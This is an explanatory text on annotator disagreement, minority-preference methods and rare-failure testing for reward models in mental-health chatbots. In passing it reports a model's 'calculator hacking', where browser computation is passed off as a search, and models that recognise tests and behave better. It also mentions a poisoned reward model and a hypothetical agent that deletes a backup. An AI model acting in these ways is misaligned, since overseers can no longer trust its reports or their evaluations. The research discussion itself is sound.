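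## What should the label be when annotators disagree?

The clinician in the last example could find a right answer, because the slang referred to self-harm. But clinicians who understand a message equally well can still disagree about the best reply. OpenAI found that clinicians agreed 71–77% of the time when judging whether ChatGPT's responses about mental health, suicide and emotional reliance were desirable, which is close to the 72.6% cited earlier for OpenAI's general annotators.

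Such percentages can make agreement look stronger than it is. If two clinicians each call 80% of responses desirable but choose them at random, they still agree 68% of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

In that case, an observed agreement of 77% gives a kappa of only 0.28, where 1 is perfect agreement. If the clinicians each called half of the responses desirable, the same 77% would give 0.54. OpenAI doesn't report what share they called desirable, so either kappa is possible. In *MHSafeEval* (2026), which tests chatbots as counsellors, a language model matched human experts on 78–87% of verdicts about harm, but kappa was only 0.33–0.39.

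### Disagreement among psychiatrists and annotators

In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) looked for the reasons annotators disagree. Three psychiatrists practised with the same written scales for 90 minutes, then rated 360 chatbot responses to invented mental health messages on eight qualities, such as empathy and potential harm. Only about 27% of the variation in their ratings came from differences between the responses. The rest came from differences between the psychiatrists and from measurement error.

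The psychiatrists disagreed most about the most dangerous subjects. On the five-point scales, their ratings deviated from their average by 0.60 points for responses that might reinforce hallucinations or support suicidal thoughts, and by 0.46 points for responses about ADHD.

Much of the disagreement was consistent. On boundaries and disclaimers, one psychiatrist gave 332 of the 360 responses a 2. A colleague gave 170 responses a 4, and the first psychiatrist gave 163 of those a 2. Both understood the scale but disagreed about a chatbot's obligations to its users. In interviews, the stricter psychiatrist wanted the chatbot to say explicitly that it was an AI and not a professional, while the other was satisfied if it suggested professional help and didn't claim to be therapy.

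Three psychiatrists are a very small sample, and reliability statistics fall when most responses get similar ratings. The stricter psychiatrist averaged 4.73 and 4.78 on the two harm scales, which leaves little room for variation. The paper describes the direction of those scales in two opposite ways, so these ratings could mean either "very harmful" or "very safe". A deviation of 0.60 points is also fairly small, so the psychiatrists may often have agreed that a response was acceptable and differed over how good it was.

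Ordinary annotators disagree about safety too. Jafari and colleagues cite DICES, a 2023 dataset of safety ratings for chatbot conversations, in which raters disagreed substantially and demographic factors predicted the disagreement. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) examined two general preference datasets with several labels per pair. Annotators disagreed about which response was better in 39% of pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2.

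The researchers sorted samples of these disagreements by cause and found errors in only 14% of the MultiPref cases and 24% of the HelpSteer2 cases. Length was the most common cause in both. Some MultiPref disagreements were about safety, such as whether a chatbot should explain "acceptable ways to physically discipline your pet". In 20% of the MultiPref cases, both responses were refusals and annotators disagreed about which was better.

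The public release of HelpSteer2 leaves out pairs with high disagreement. A developer who downloads it gets cleaner labels but misses many of the contested cases and any record that people disagreed about them.

### What a single score does with a split

Suppose 60% of annotators prefer reply A and 40% prefer reply B, and the developer trains a reward model on all their votes. The Bradley–Terry loss is lowest at

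score gap = log(0.6 / 0.4) = 0.41

The gap is the same whether every annotator finds the replies nearly equal and chooses A six times in ten, or 60% are certain that A is better while 40% are certain that it is dangerous. The policy's choice of reply hardly matters in the first case, but it matters a great deal in the second.

Developers often keep only the majority vote, which widens the gap further because no remaining label favours B. Zhang and colleagues trained a reward model on HelpSteer2's combined ratings. Its scores for the two responses in a pair differed by 1.57 points on average when annotators agreed on the better one, and by almost as much, 1.34 points, when they were strongly divided. The difference was 0.86 points when most annotators called the pair a tie.

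Training the policy can widen the split further, as in the earlier example of flattery. If the policy starts out giving A and B equally often, and λ, the strength of optimisation, is 4, a gap of 0.41 leads it to give A 84% of the time.

A reward model's ranking of replies can depend on which other replies the developer includes. Lin and Brown (2026), in *Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences*, restate a theorem from earlier work on distributional preference learning. With unlimited data, a single reward model ranks replies by their Borda count, the average share of votes each reply wins against the others.

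Suppose annotators rank three replies to someone who mentions suicidal thoughts. Reply X discusses the person's feelings and then gives a helpline number, reply Y does the same in the opposite order, and reply Z gives only the number. If 60% of annotators rank them X, Y, Z and 40% rank them Y, Z, X, then X wins 60% of its votes against each of the others. Y wins 40% against X but 100% against Z, for an average of 70%, so the reward model scores Y highest even though most annotators rank X first. Without Z, X would have scored highest.

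Oversampling makes the reward model depend more on which clinicians happen to label the rare pairs. Suppose the right label for five of 100 crisis pairs depends on whether a reply must say that it comes from an AI, and clinicians split 60 to 40 on that question. If a different clinician labels each pair, there is a 32% chance that most of the five labels follow the minority view. If one clinician labels all five, the chance is 40%. Under the square-root sampling described earlier, each pair appears about 24 times, so the reward model trains on about 120 labels that may look like a firm preference but come from at most five people.

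### Giving minority labels less weight

One remedy is to treat labels that go against the majority as unreliable. *When Preferences Diverge* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) does this for image generators with Adaptive-DPO, which trains on preference pairs without a reward model. The paper counts both careless mistakes and unusual tastes as minority labels. In one of its examples, 18 of 25 people preferred one image, but the dataset records the other as better.

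The method compares each label with the predictions of several versions of the model from different points in training. It calculates

suspicion = average probability of the opposite label × variance of the score gaps

and multiplies the pair's loss by 1/(1 + k × suspicion), where k is a constant. If the versions give the opposite label an average probability of 0.8 and their gaps have a variance of 2.5, the suspicion is 2. With k at 1, the pair keeps a third of its weight.

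The best argument for this approach is that wrong labels harm training and the method needs no extra annotators. When the researchers reversed a random 20% of labels, a standard measure of image quality fell from 0.16 to 0.00, which cancelled about half the gain from preference training. Their suspicion measure also tended to be higher for reversed labels.

But they acknowledge that random reversals differ from real minority preferences. A reversed label usually contradicts a preference that most people share, so this test favours any method that suppresses minority labels, and it can't show what happens when the minority is right.

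An image generator that ignores an unusual taste does little harm, but in a crisis pair the minority may be the one annotator in twenty who recognises a reference to self-harm. The formula also treats rare labels unevenly. If all versions of the model reject a label by the same margin, the variance is zero and the pair keeps its full weight. If their predictions vary, as they might on an unfamiliar emergency, the pair loses weight even when its label is correct.

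### Protecting the smaller group

Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, assume the opposite, that a minority's preferences deserve protection. They had GPT-4 simulate annotators from two groups with different preferences, then trained a single reward model on mixtures of their labels.

| Majority to minority | Accuracy for the majority | Accuracy for the minority |
|---|---|---|
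| 1:1 | 66.8% | 70.4% |
| 2:1 | 72.8% | 48.8% |
| 6:1 | 72.4% | 45.2% |
| 10:1 | 71.6% | 42.0% |

A ratio of two to one was enough to bring accuracy for the minority below the 50% expected from guessing. A developer might not notice, because overall accuracy on test data with the same 10:1 mixture would be 68.9%, slightly higher than the 68.6% for the evenly mixed data.

MaxMin-RLHF trains several reward models instead of one. It assigns each annotator to the reward model that best predicts their labels, retrains each model on the labels of its assigned annotators, and repeats both steps. It then trains the policy to raise its score from the reward model of whichever group is currently worst off. This resembles group-robust training, except that the groups consist of annotators instead of prompts.

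The resulting policy beat the starting model in 57.5% of comparisons under one group's preferences and 60.0% under the other's. With a single reward model trained on a 10:1 mixture, the figures were 55.1% for the majority and 45.1% for the minority. But Chakraborty and colleagues seem to have trained the MaxMin reward models on an even mixture, so the fairer comparison is with the single reward model trained at 1:1, where the figures were 56.0% and 52.0%. The test used only 50 prompts, so chance could explain much of the remaining difference.

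Deciding which group is worst off is also difficult. Adding 5 points to every score from one group's reward model changes none of its predicted preferences, but it could make that group look well served. Preference pairs alone can't establish a common scale across groups, so the developer has to choose one.

In high-stakes cases, it may also be wrong to follow the group with the lowest score. In an experiment by Williams and colleagues, some simulated users gave positive feedback when a therapy chatbot encouraged harmful urges. If a developer measured those users' interests by their ratings, protecting those interests would mean encouraging the urges.

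In *PAFO*, Zhao, Ni and colleagues (2026) try to serve smaller groups without making the reward model worse for the majority. They train one reward model on everyone's data, then train a separate copy further on each minority group's pairs to make a specialist for that group. Finally, they train a single reward model to match the relevant specialist's predictions on each pair while also fitting the original labels. This final model receives information about the user, including past choices, but doesn't require the user's group as input.

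They tested it on two datasets. In Personal-LLM, the minority was the 15% of users with the least common preferences. In DSP, it consisted of three groups with 5% of users each.

| Reward model | Personal-LLM: minority | Personal-LLM: majority | DSP: minority | DSP: majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 56.7% | 87.9% | 31.5% | 78.8% |
| With information about the user | 70.3% | 89.3% | 69.7% | 78.4% |
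| With extra weight on minority pairs | 73.3% | 90.1% | 72.7% | 76.4% |
| PAFO | 75.0% | 91.1% | 74.5% | 78.7% |

Most of the improvement comes from giving the reward model information about who the user is. On DSP, that accounts for 38 of the 43 points the minority gains. The reweighted model seems to use the same information, and the extra weight adds about three points. PAFO adds nearly two more and avoids most of the small loss for the majority.

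These groups preferred different styles, and it is sensible to give each user the style they like, but following a user's preference may not be sensible in an emergency. The sleepless user with the business plan would probably prefer the enthusiastic reply, so a reward model that predicted this user's preference more accurately would be a worse guide to what the policy should say.

### Keeping the spread of labels

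A developer can also record the disagreement in the label itself. If 60% of annotators prefer a response, its soft label is 0.6, which again gives a gap of 0.41. Like label smoothing, this limits the reward model's certainty, and the developer doesn't have to decide which group is right.

In *From Soft Targets to Reward Signals*, Lin, Wei and colleagues (2026) tested different ways of assigning soft labels, though they built the labels from a model's predictions instead of annotators' votes. With the Bradley–Terry loss, soft labels reduced the average score gap by about 10%. When the researchers shuffled the same labels among pairs, the gap fell by 18%. Accuracy hardly changed in either case, so a developer who attached the uncertainty to the wrong pairs would be unlikely to discover the mistake by checking accuracy.

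A reward model trained on soft labels still produces one score per response, so it can't distinguish shared uncertainty from a dispute between two confident groups. A distributional reward model can, because it predicts a range of judgements for each response. In *Diverging Preferences*, one such model predicts the share of annotators who would give each rating from 1 to 5. Multiplying the predicted shares of 1s and 5s gives a measure of how divisive the response is. The result is 0 if everyone would give a 3, and 0.25 if half would give a 1 and half a 5.

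They then tested whether reward models could identify contested pairs. Given one strongly contested pair and one on which annotators agreed, a standard Bradley–Terry model identified the contested one 44–49% of the time, slightly worse than guessing. Their distributional models did so 58–65% of the time and were about as accurate as the Bradley–Terry model at predicting which response annotators preferred. An earlier distributional method identified the contested pair 55–57% of the time but predicted preferences much less accurately.

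A success rate of 65% is too low to rely on in crisis cases, though it could help a developer choose which pairs to send to several annotators. The models also learned from datasets with at least three labels per pair, but a rare crisis pair may have only one.

The developer must still turn the predicted range into a target for the policy. One cautious option is to subtract one standard deviation from the average score. Suppose a warm, informal reply averages 1 point with a standard deviation of 2, because some annotators think it dangerous. A more careful reply averages 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.5. Their adjusted scores are −1 and 0, so training favors the careful reply.

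This can also favour bland replies that nobody strongly dislikes. One of the psychiatrists in the study by Jafari and colleagues warned that a safe reply can be so cold or generic that the person closes the chat and doesn't try again.

### Replacing votes with a written rule

A developer can decide what a good reply must do and write it down, as OpenAI did in the guides it developed with clinicians, instead of counting annotators' votes. A specific rule can settle disputes that a general scale leaves open. If the rule says the chatbot must state that it is an AI, the two psychiatrists who disagreed about boundaries could give the same label even if one dislikes the rule. Outsiders can also read the rule and object to it, which is difficult with an average of ratings.

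Some evidence suggests that written criteria help people agree. *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations of Model Responses* (2026) reports substantial agreement among people who applied criteria for responses to users with symptoms of psychosis. Psychologists and psychiatrists helped develop the criteria, but the raters were not domain experts. They may have agreed partly because they had no clinical approach of their own. The psychiatrists in Jafari and colleagues' study also had written scales, but they still disagreed widely.

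Rules also let an AI system do the labelling, with some loss of accuracy. In *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (2026), GPT-4o and clinicians used the same scale to rate chatbots' responses to simulated suicide risk. In 61 of 1,350 comparisons (4.5%), GPT-4o gave one of the two better ratings to a response that a clinician had given the worst rating, high potential for harm. GPT-4o used the worst rating 21.8% of the time. If clinicians used it about as often, GPT-4o missed roughly one in five of the responses they rated that way.

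An AI judge without a specific rule may take a side when annotators disagree. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang and colleagues studied pairs of responses where annotators were divided over whether a chatbot should comply or refuse. A language model judge chose the complying response in 68% of the pairs and the refusal in 18%.

The main objection to a rule is that the people who write it impose their own view on everyone else. Clinical training doesn't determine how much risk a company should accept in exchange for a warmer reply. A rule can also be too blunt. For instance, a developer might reject any reply that even one clinician considers unsafe. If five clinicians review each reply and each independently objects to 5% of the acceptable ones, this rule rejects about 23% of acceptable replies, which could lead to over-refusal.

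For a small set of crisis pairs, a written rule still seems the best basis for the label, because someone will choose between the competing views anyway and a rule makes that choice visible. The developer should keep the individual ratings alongside the label. If experienced clinicians repeatedly disagree with the label the rule requires, the rule may need an exception.

### Does everyone at least agree on safety?

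Imbalance between groups would matter less if people with different tastes all rejected the same dangerous behaviour. Lin and Brown study this case by assuming that each person's reward is the sum of a personal part and a shared penalty for unsafe actions. If the penalty exceeds 2 × L × the largest personal reward for one step, where L is the number of steps, everyone prefers every safe course of action to every unsafe one. With 50 steps and personal rewards of at most 1 point, the penalty must exceed 100 points. Lin and Brown prove that when the penalty is this large, a single reward model with unlimited data will also rank every safe course above every unsafe one, whatever the sizes of the groups.

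An experiment tested this with simulated robots, using preferences computed from known rewards. One group supplied ten times as much data as the others. In one task, this group wanted the robot to stay still while others wanted it to move fast, but everyone wanted it to avoid certain areas. The reward model learned to score safe behaviour above unsafe behaviour, but it gave too much reward to that group's preferred speed.

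That second lesson caused problems when Lin and Brown reused the reward model for new tasks. The robots behaved unsafely on many tasks when the model's scores had a low weight, and raising the weight made them safe but left them doing well mainly on tasks that suited the majority. Lin and Brown's own method learns a range of behaviours that different users prefer and lets the robot choose among them. Its performance was close to that of methods given the true safety penalty.

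They also tried a very simple language task with one question, three types of answer, and two groups that supplied 80% and 20% of the data. A policy trained only for the new task had an average safety cost of 0.24. Their method reduced this to 0.00, but it also reduced the task reward from 0.95 to 0.75.

All of these experiments assume that annotators agree about safety. Lin and Brown warn that this may not hold in practice, and their robots became less safe when random errors corrupted the preference labels. A real dispute about safety would be harder to deal with. Suppose two groups are each certain that the other's preferred reply is the dangerous one, and one group supplies ten times as many labels. A single reward model would favour the larger group's reply by log(10), or 2.3 points, and the proof would not protect the smaller group.

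Nearly everyone would presumably reject a reply that explains a method of suicide, but they might disagree about how firmly a chatbot should press a reluctant person to call an emergency service. Jafari and colleagues think the psychiatrists' disagreement about suicide probably reflects differences in their tolerance for risk and in how directive they think a chatbot should be.

A developer can check for such disputes before changing any weights by having clinicians with different approaches label the same crisis pairs. If the clinicians all choose the same reply, it makes little difference which of them labels similar pairs later. If they disagree, the developer needs to decide on a label before training the reward model on that pair 24 times.

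## How would a developer know that rare cases are now judged well?

After settling the labels and training a new reward model, a developer needs to check whether it judges new crises correctly. Overall accuracy is almost no help. A reward model that ranks 95% of common pairs correctly but only 50% of the rarest 0.1%, no better than chance, scores 94.96% overall. Raising its accuracy on the rare pairs to 95% would add less than 0.05 points, while the sampling error on a test of 10,000 random pairs is typically about 0.2 points.

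### Testing each kind of case separately

In stratified testing, the developer divides the test pairs by kind of case and measures accuracy on each kind. For 95% confidence, the number of pairs it needs is

pairs = 1.96² × accuracy × (1 − accuracy) / margin²

where the margin is the largest error the developer will accept. At an accuracy of 50%, the worst case, a margin of 5 points takes 385 pairs. At 90%, it takes 139.

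These numbers don't depend on how rare the cases are in real traffic, but the developer will probably have to find them with a classifier or ask clinicians to write them. If the same classifier found the training examples, the training and test sets will both lack the cases it misses, and the result will look too good.

The formula also assumes that the pairs are independent. Suppose the 385 pairs come from only 77 conversations, with five pairs each, and the reward model's results on pairs from the same conversation have a correlation of 0.5. The test is then only as precise as one with about 128 independent pairs, and the margin grows to almost 9 points.

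Wrong labels also make the test less reliable. If 10% of the test labels are wrong, a perfect reward model scores 90%, and a model that has learned the annotators' mistakes can score higher.

### What current benchmarks cover

Public benchmarks use broad categories. RewardBench covers chat, reasoning and safety, and RewardBench 2 covers factuality, focus, instruction following, mathematics, safety and the handling of ties. *RMGAP* (Zhou and Li, 2026) describes two others: RM-Bench, which tests whether reward models notice subtle changes in content without favouring a style, and RMB, which covers 49 real-world scenarios. A single safety score can hide a complete failure on one kind of case. If 10 of 500 safety pairs concerned mania and a reward model got all 10 wrong, those errors would lower its safety score by only 2 percentage points.

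RMGAP tests whether reward models adapt to what different users want. Each of its 1,097 items has four responses that differ in formality, length, technicality, objectivity and structure. Language models wrote a specific request to suit each response. For a question about armed robbery, one request calls for a precise legal definition and another for an explanation for teenagers at a safety workshop.

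Zhou and Li tested 24 reward model configurations, and the best one ranked 69.97% of pairs correctly. That configuration ranked four responses in the same order under three wordings of a request only 57.95% of the time. No configuration picked the right response out of four more than 49.27% of the time, where guessing would give 25%.

The same model scored 73.24% on RMGAP's safety section, but that section contains no dangerous requests. Zhou and Li chose harmless prompts that sound alarming and removed responses that refused. The score therefore measures how well a reward model matches style to a request, and isn't evidence of how well it judges emergencies.

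*Preference Instability in Reward Models* is more relevant to safety because it used 2,312 pairs of responses from the harmlessness part of Anthropic's public dataset. In one test, GPT-4o rephrased the words in both responses that most affected the reward model's scores. In another, the researchers added a warning to the better response and an endorsement, such as "This response is helpful and safe for general users", to the worse one.

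The larger Skywork model, for example, ranked 61.9% of the original pairs correctly. Rewording reversed its preference in 41.0% of those, which left 36.5% of all pairs correct. The same calculation for the other models gives:

| Reward model | Correct on original pairs | Still correct after rewording | Still correct after added phrases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork, 8 billion parameters | 61.9% | 36.5% | 39.6% |
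| Skywork, 4 billion parameters | 63.8% | 39.7% | 42.7% |
| Beaver, 7 billion parameters | 53.0% | 24.8% | 12.7% |
| Deliberately poisoned model, 7 billion parameters | 73.9% | 51.2% | 54.2% |

These are worst-case figures, because the researchers searched for changes that would reverse correct rankings and never altered the pairs the reward model had ranked wrongly. Rewording can also affect the quality of a reply. In one example, it added "Wow" to the start of a careful reply about drinking, which a clinician might reasonably mark down.

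The paper's main results show accuracy of 100% before alteration and 0% after it because they include only pairs whose preference the researchers had managed to reverse. Its other figures for altered pairs measure how many pairs a repair corrected. For the larger Skywork model, a correction based on its internal features restored the right preference in 81.3% of the pairs with added phrases but only 20.5% of the reworded ones.

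The larger Skywork model scored 87.0% on RewardBench 2 but only 61.9% on the unaltered harmlessness pairs. Wrong labels probably explain part of the difference, since about a quarter of the labels in Anthropic's dataset are disputed. Even so, a high benchmark score doesn't guarantee good results on another set of safety pairs.

### Testing the policy as well

Even a reward model that ranked all 385 crisis pairs correctly could train a policy badly, because the policy may learn high-scoring responses that the test didn't include. Zhou and Li acknowledge that they didn't check whether a good result on RMGAP leads to a better policy.

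A developer therefore also has to sample the trained policy's responses to held-out crisis prompts and have clinicians judge them. It makes sense to start with the responses the reward model scores highest, because a dangerous one among them reveals a mistake that further training would amplify.

The starting policy may already have handled crises well, so a good result after training doesn't prove that the reward model improved. To isolate the reward model's effect, the developer can train two policies from the same starting point, one with the old reward model and one with the new. If the new reward model cuts the failure rate from 5% to 2.5%, the developer must test each policy on about 900 independent crisis conversations to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

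### How many clean trials are enough?

When failures are very rare, a test may find none. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent trials is (1 − p)^n. That chance drops to 5% when p is about 3/n, so a developer who sees no failures in n trials can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below roughly 3/n.

By this rule, 385 trials without a failure only show that the failure rate is below about 0.8%. Showing that it is below 0.01% takes about 30,000 trials without a failure, or about 47,000 with one failure. If the judge misses one failure in five, it takes 37,500 trials with no detected failures. The trials also have to be crisis conversations, not random messages.

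Asking the same question 30,000 times isn't enough either, because the failure rate varies between questions. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) found that even harmless-looking rewrites of a question can change the probability of a harmful response by several orders of magnitude.

Checking only one response to each question can be just as misleading. Angell and colleagues put 313 harmful questions to Llama 3.1 8B without a jailbreak. When the model generated the most probable word at every step, it answered 1.6% of them harmfully. When they randomly sampled 10,000 responses per question, 74.0% of the questions produced at least one harmful response.

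An automated judge classified responses as harmful or harmless, and even rare errors add up over so many samples. If the judge wrongly flagged one harmless response in 10,000, those errors alone would result in at least one flagged response for 63% of the questions. The judge was probably more accurate than that, because it flagged responses to only 17.9% of the questions for another model, Olmo 3 7B.

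Angell and colleagues reduce the number of samples with importance sampling. They alter the model's internal activity to make harmful responses more common, sample from this unsafe version, and give each response a weight:

weight = probability under the original model / probability under the unsafe version

Suppose the original model gives a harmful response once in 10,000 attempts and the unsafe version once in ten. In 500 samples, the unsafe version gives about 50 harmful responses. If each has a weight of 0.001, the estimated rate for the original is 50 × 0.001 / 500, or 0.01%. In tests, the method matched ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. The method works well only if the unsafe version fails in the same ways as the original. For instance, a version altered to stop refusing might rarely encourage a delusion.

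### Hard tests and replayed conversations

A developer can find more failures by testing on cases that models tend to get wrong. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes tests built around cases that the company's existing models did not handle ideally. The earlier model's score of 27% for mental health, reported above, comes from one of these tests. OpenAI warns that the error rates don't represent average traffic, so the score doesn't mean that ChatGPT mishandled 73% of such conversations.

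Tests of this kind can also exaggerate an improvement. Suppose two models each fail in 5% of conversations, independently of each other. On a test made up entirely of the first model's failures, the first scores 0% and the second 95%, although neither is better. OpenAI's test wasn't that extreme, and clinicians also found an improvement, but a developer should confirm such gains on cases chosen without looking at either model's responses.

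OpenAI estimates how often a new model will fail in ordinary use by replaying recent conversations. It removes the old model's last response, has the new model write another, and uses automated graders to look for bad behaviour. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) compares predictions for 20 kinds of behaviour with the rates measured after release. The typical prediction was off by a factor of 1.5, though the worst errors were about ten times larger. When a rate changed by at least half, replay predicted the change better than the hard tests did.

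Replay also makes it harder for a model to recognise that it is being tested and behave better as a result. GPT-5.2 classified 5.1% of replayed conversations as tests, compared with 5.4% of real ones and nearly all of the traditional tests, most of which were synthetic.

But OpenAI doesn't expect replay to measure behaviour that occurs in fewer than one in 200,000 messages. If 0.01% of messages show signs of psychosis or mania and the policy mishandles 5% of them, the failures occur in one message in 200,000. A developer that halved this failure rate could not rely on replaying ordinary traffic to confirm the improvement, and would have to replay crisis conversations instead.

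### Forecasting the worst of many queries

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) try to predict failures too rare to appear in a small test. They start from each query's elicitation probability, the chance that the model's response to it shows the unwanted behaviour. A query that has never produced a failure may still have a probability of 0.1% or 1%. The highest probabilities in a small test give some idea of how high they would go in a larger one.

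The method converts each probability p into a score:

score = −log(−log p)

Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with unusually large values, suggests that the highest scores often fall roughly on a straight line when plotted against the logarithm of how rare they are. Jones and colleagues fit this line to the ten highest scores and extend it.

For example, suppose one query in 100 has a score of at least −2, and one in 1,000 has a score of at least −1.5. Each tenfold increase in the number of queries then adds 0.5 to the highest score expected:

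| Number of queries | Highest score expected | Chance of failure on the riskiest query |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | −2.0 | 0.06% |
| 1,000 | −1.5 | 1.1% |
| 10,000 | −1.0 | 6.6% |
| 100,000 | −0.5 | 19% |

From 1,000 queries, the developer would predict that the riskiest of 100,000 fails about one time in five.

Jones and colleagues tested this on Claude models with queries about making dangerous chemicals and biological substances. When they used 900 queries to predict the riskiest of 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true probability. Across all their settings for this test, 72% of the forecasts were that close, and 34% were too low. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50, so some of the remaining forecasts must have been far off. Most of the probabilities were tiny, however, and in absolute terms the average error was less than 2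 percentage points.

Those results mostly concern the probability of one particular harmful sentence, which takes little compute to calculate. In a smaller experiment, Jones and colleagues sampled full responses and checked them for a key word. The forecasts in that experiment were more accurate, with an average error of 0.17 orders of magnitude.

The method assumes that the line stays straight and that the test queries come from the same mixture as real use. Jones and colleagues did not study changes in that mixture, and they extrapolated by at most three orders of magnitude. Going from 1,000 test queries to a billion real ones would require extrapolating by six.

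Later tests support the method only in part. Angell and colleagues replaced the single harmful sentence with their own estimates of how often a model responds harmfully, and report accurate forecasts for unseen queries. In *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) used real user messages marked as toxic and forecast the highest probability that a response would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven language models they tested, by 1.8 orders of magnitude in an example they chose to illustrate a large error.

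One explanation they give matters especially for crises. If a rare kind of query is much riskier than the others and the test set happens to contain none, the line describes only the common kinds. A random sample of 1,000 messages would probably contain none with signs of psychosis or mania, so a forecast from it would not measure how the policy treats people with those symptoms.

Schwarzer and Niekum propose training the model so that the forecast becomes more accurate. On the toxic messages, one version of this training reduced the squared forecast error by a factor of 3.2 while changing the model very little. But the training needs a large set of queries that includes the rare kinds, and they tested it only on kinds the model had trained on.

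These forecasts all concern policies. A developer could adapt the method to a reward model by using the probability it assigns to the wrong response in each pair, though the same assumptions would apply.

### Kinds of case that nobody has listed

Stratified testing covers only the kinds of case on the developer's list. If nobody has thought of an agent that deletes a backup to free up disk space, no group of test pairs will include one. The reward model can then score 95% on every group and still give a higher reward to deleting the backup than to keeping it.

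Replay can reveal some problems that nobody listed in advance, because an automated auditor can search the new responses for anything odd. OpenAI says this would have exposed "calculator hacking" before release, in which a model used its browser as a calculator and presented the result as a search. But calculator hacking was the most common misbehaviour OpenAI measured in that study, and a failure that occurs once in ten million conversations would probably not appear in a million replays.

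A clean review can still miss many rare kinds of failure. If someone reads 30,000 random conversations and finds no unlisted kind of failure, the 3/n rule puts the combined rate of all unlisted kinds at no more than about 0.01% of conversations. That limit still allows for 100 different kinds that each occur once in a million conversations.

A developer can use the failures it has already found to roughly estimate how likely the next one is to be of a new kind. Under the Good–Turing estimate, a statistical method, that chance is about equal to the number of kinds seen exactly once divided by the total number of failures. If a random sample of 2,000 failures includes 40 kinds that appear only once, about 2% of further failures should be of a kind the developer hasn't seen. The estimate depends on how finely the developer divides failures into kinds. It also leaves out failures that reviewers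 don't recognise, such as an enthusiastic reply to the sleepless user's business plan if they consider the reply good.
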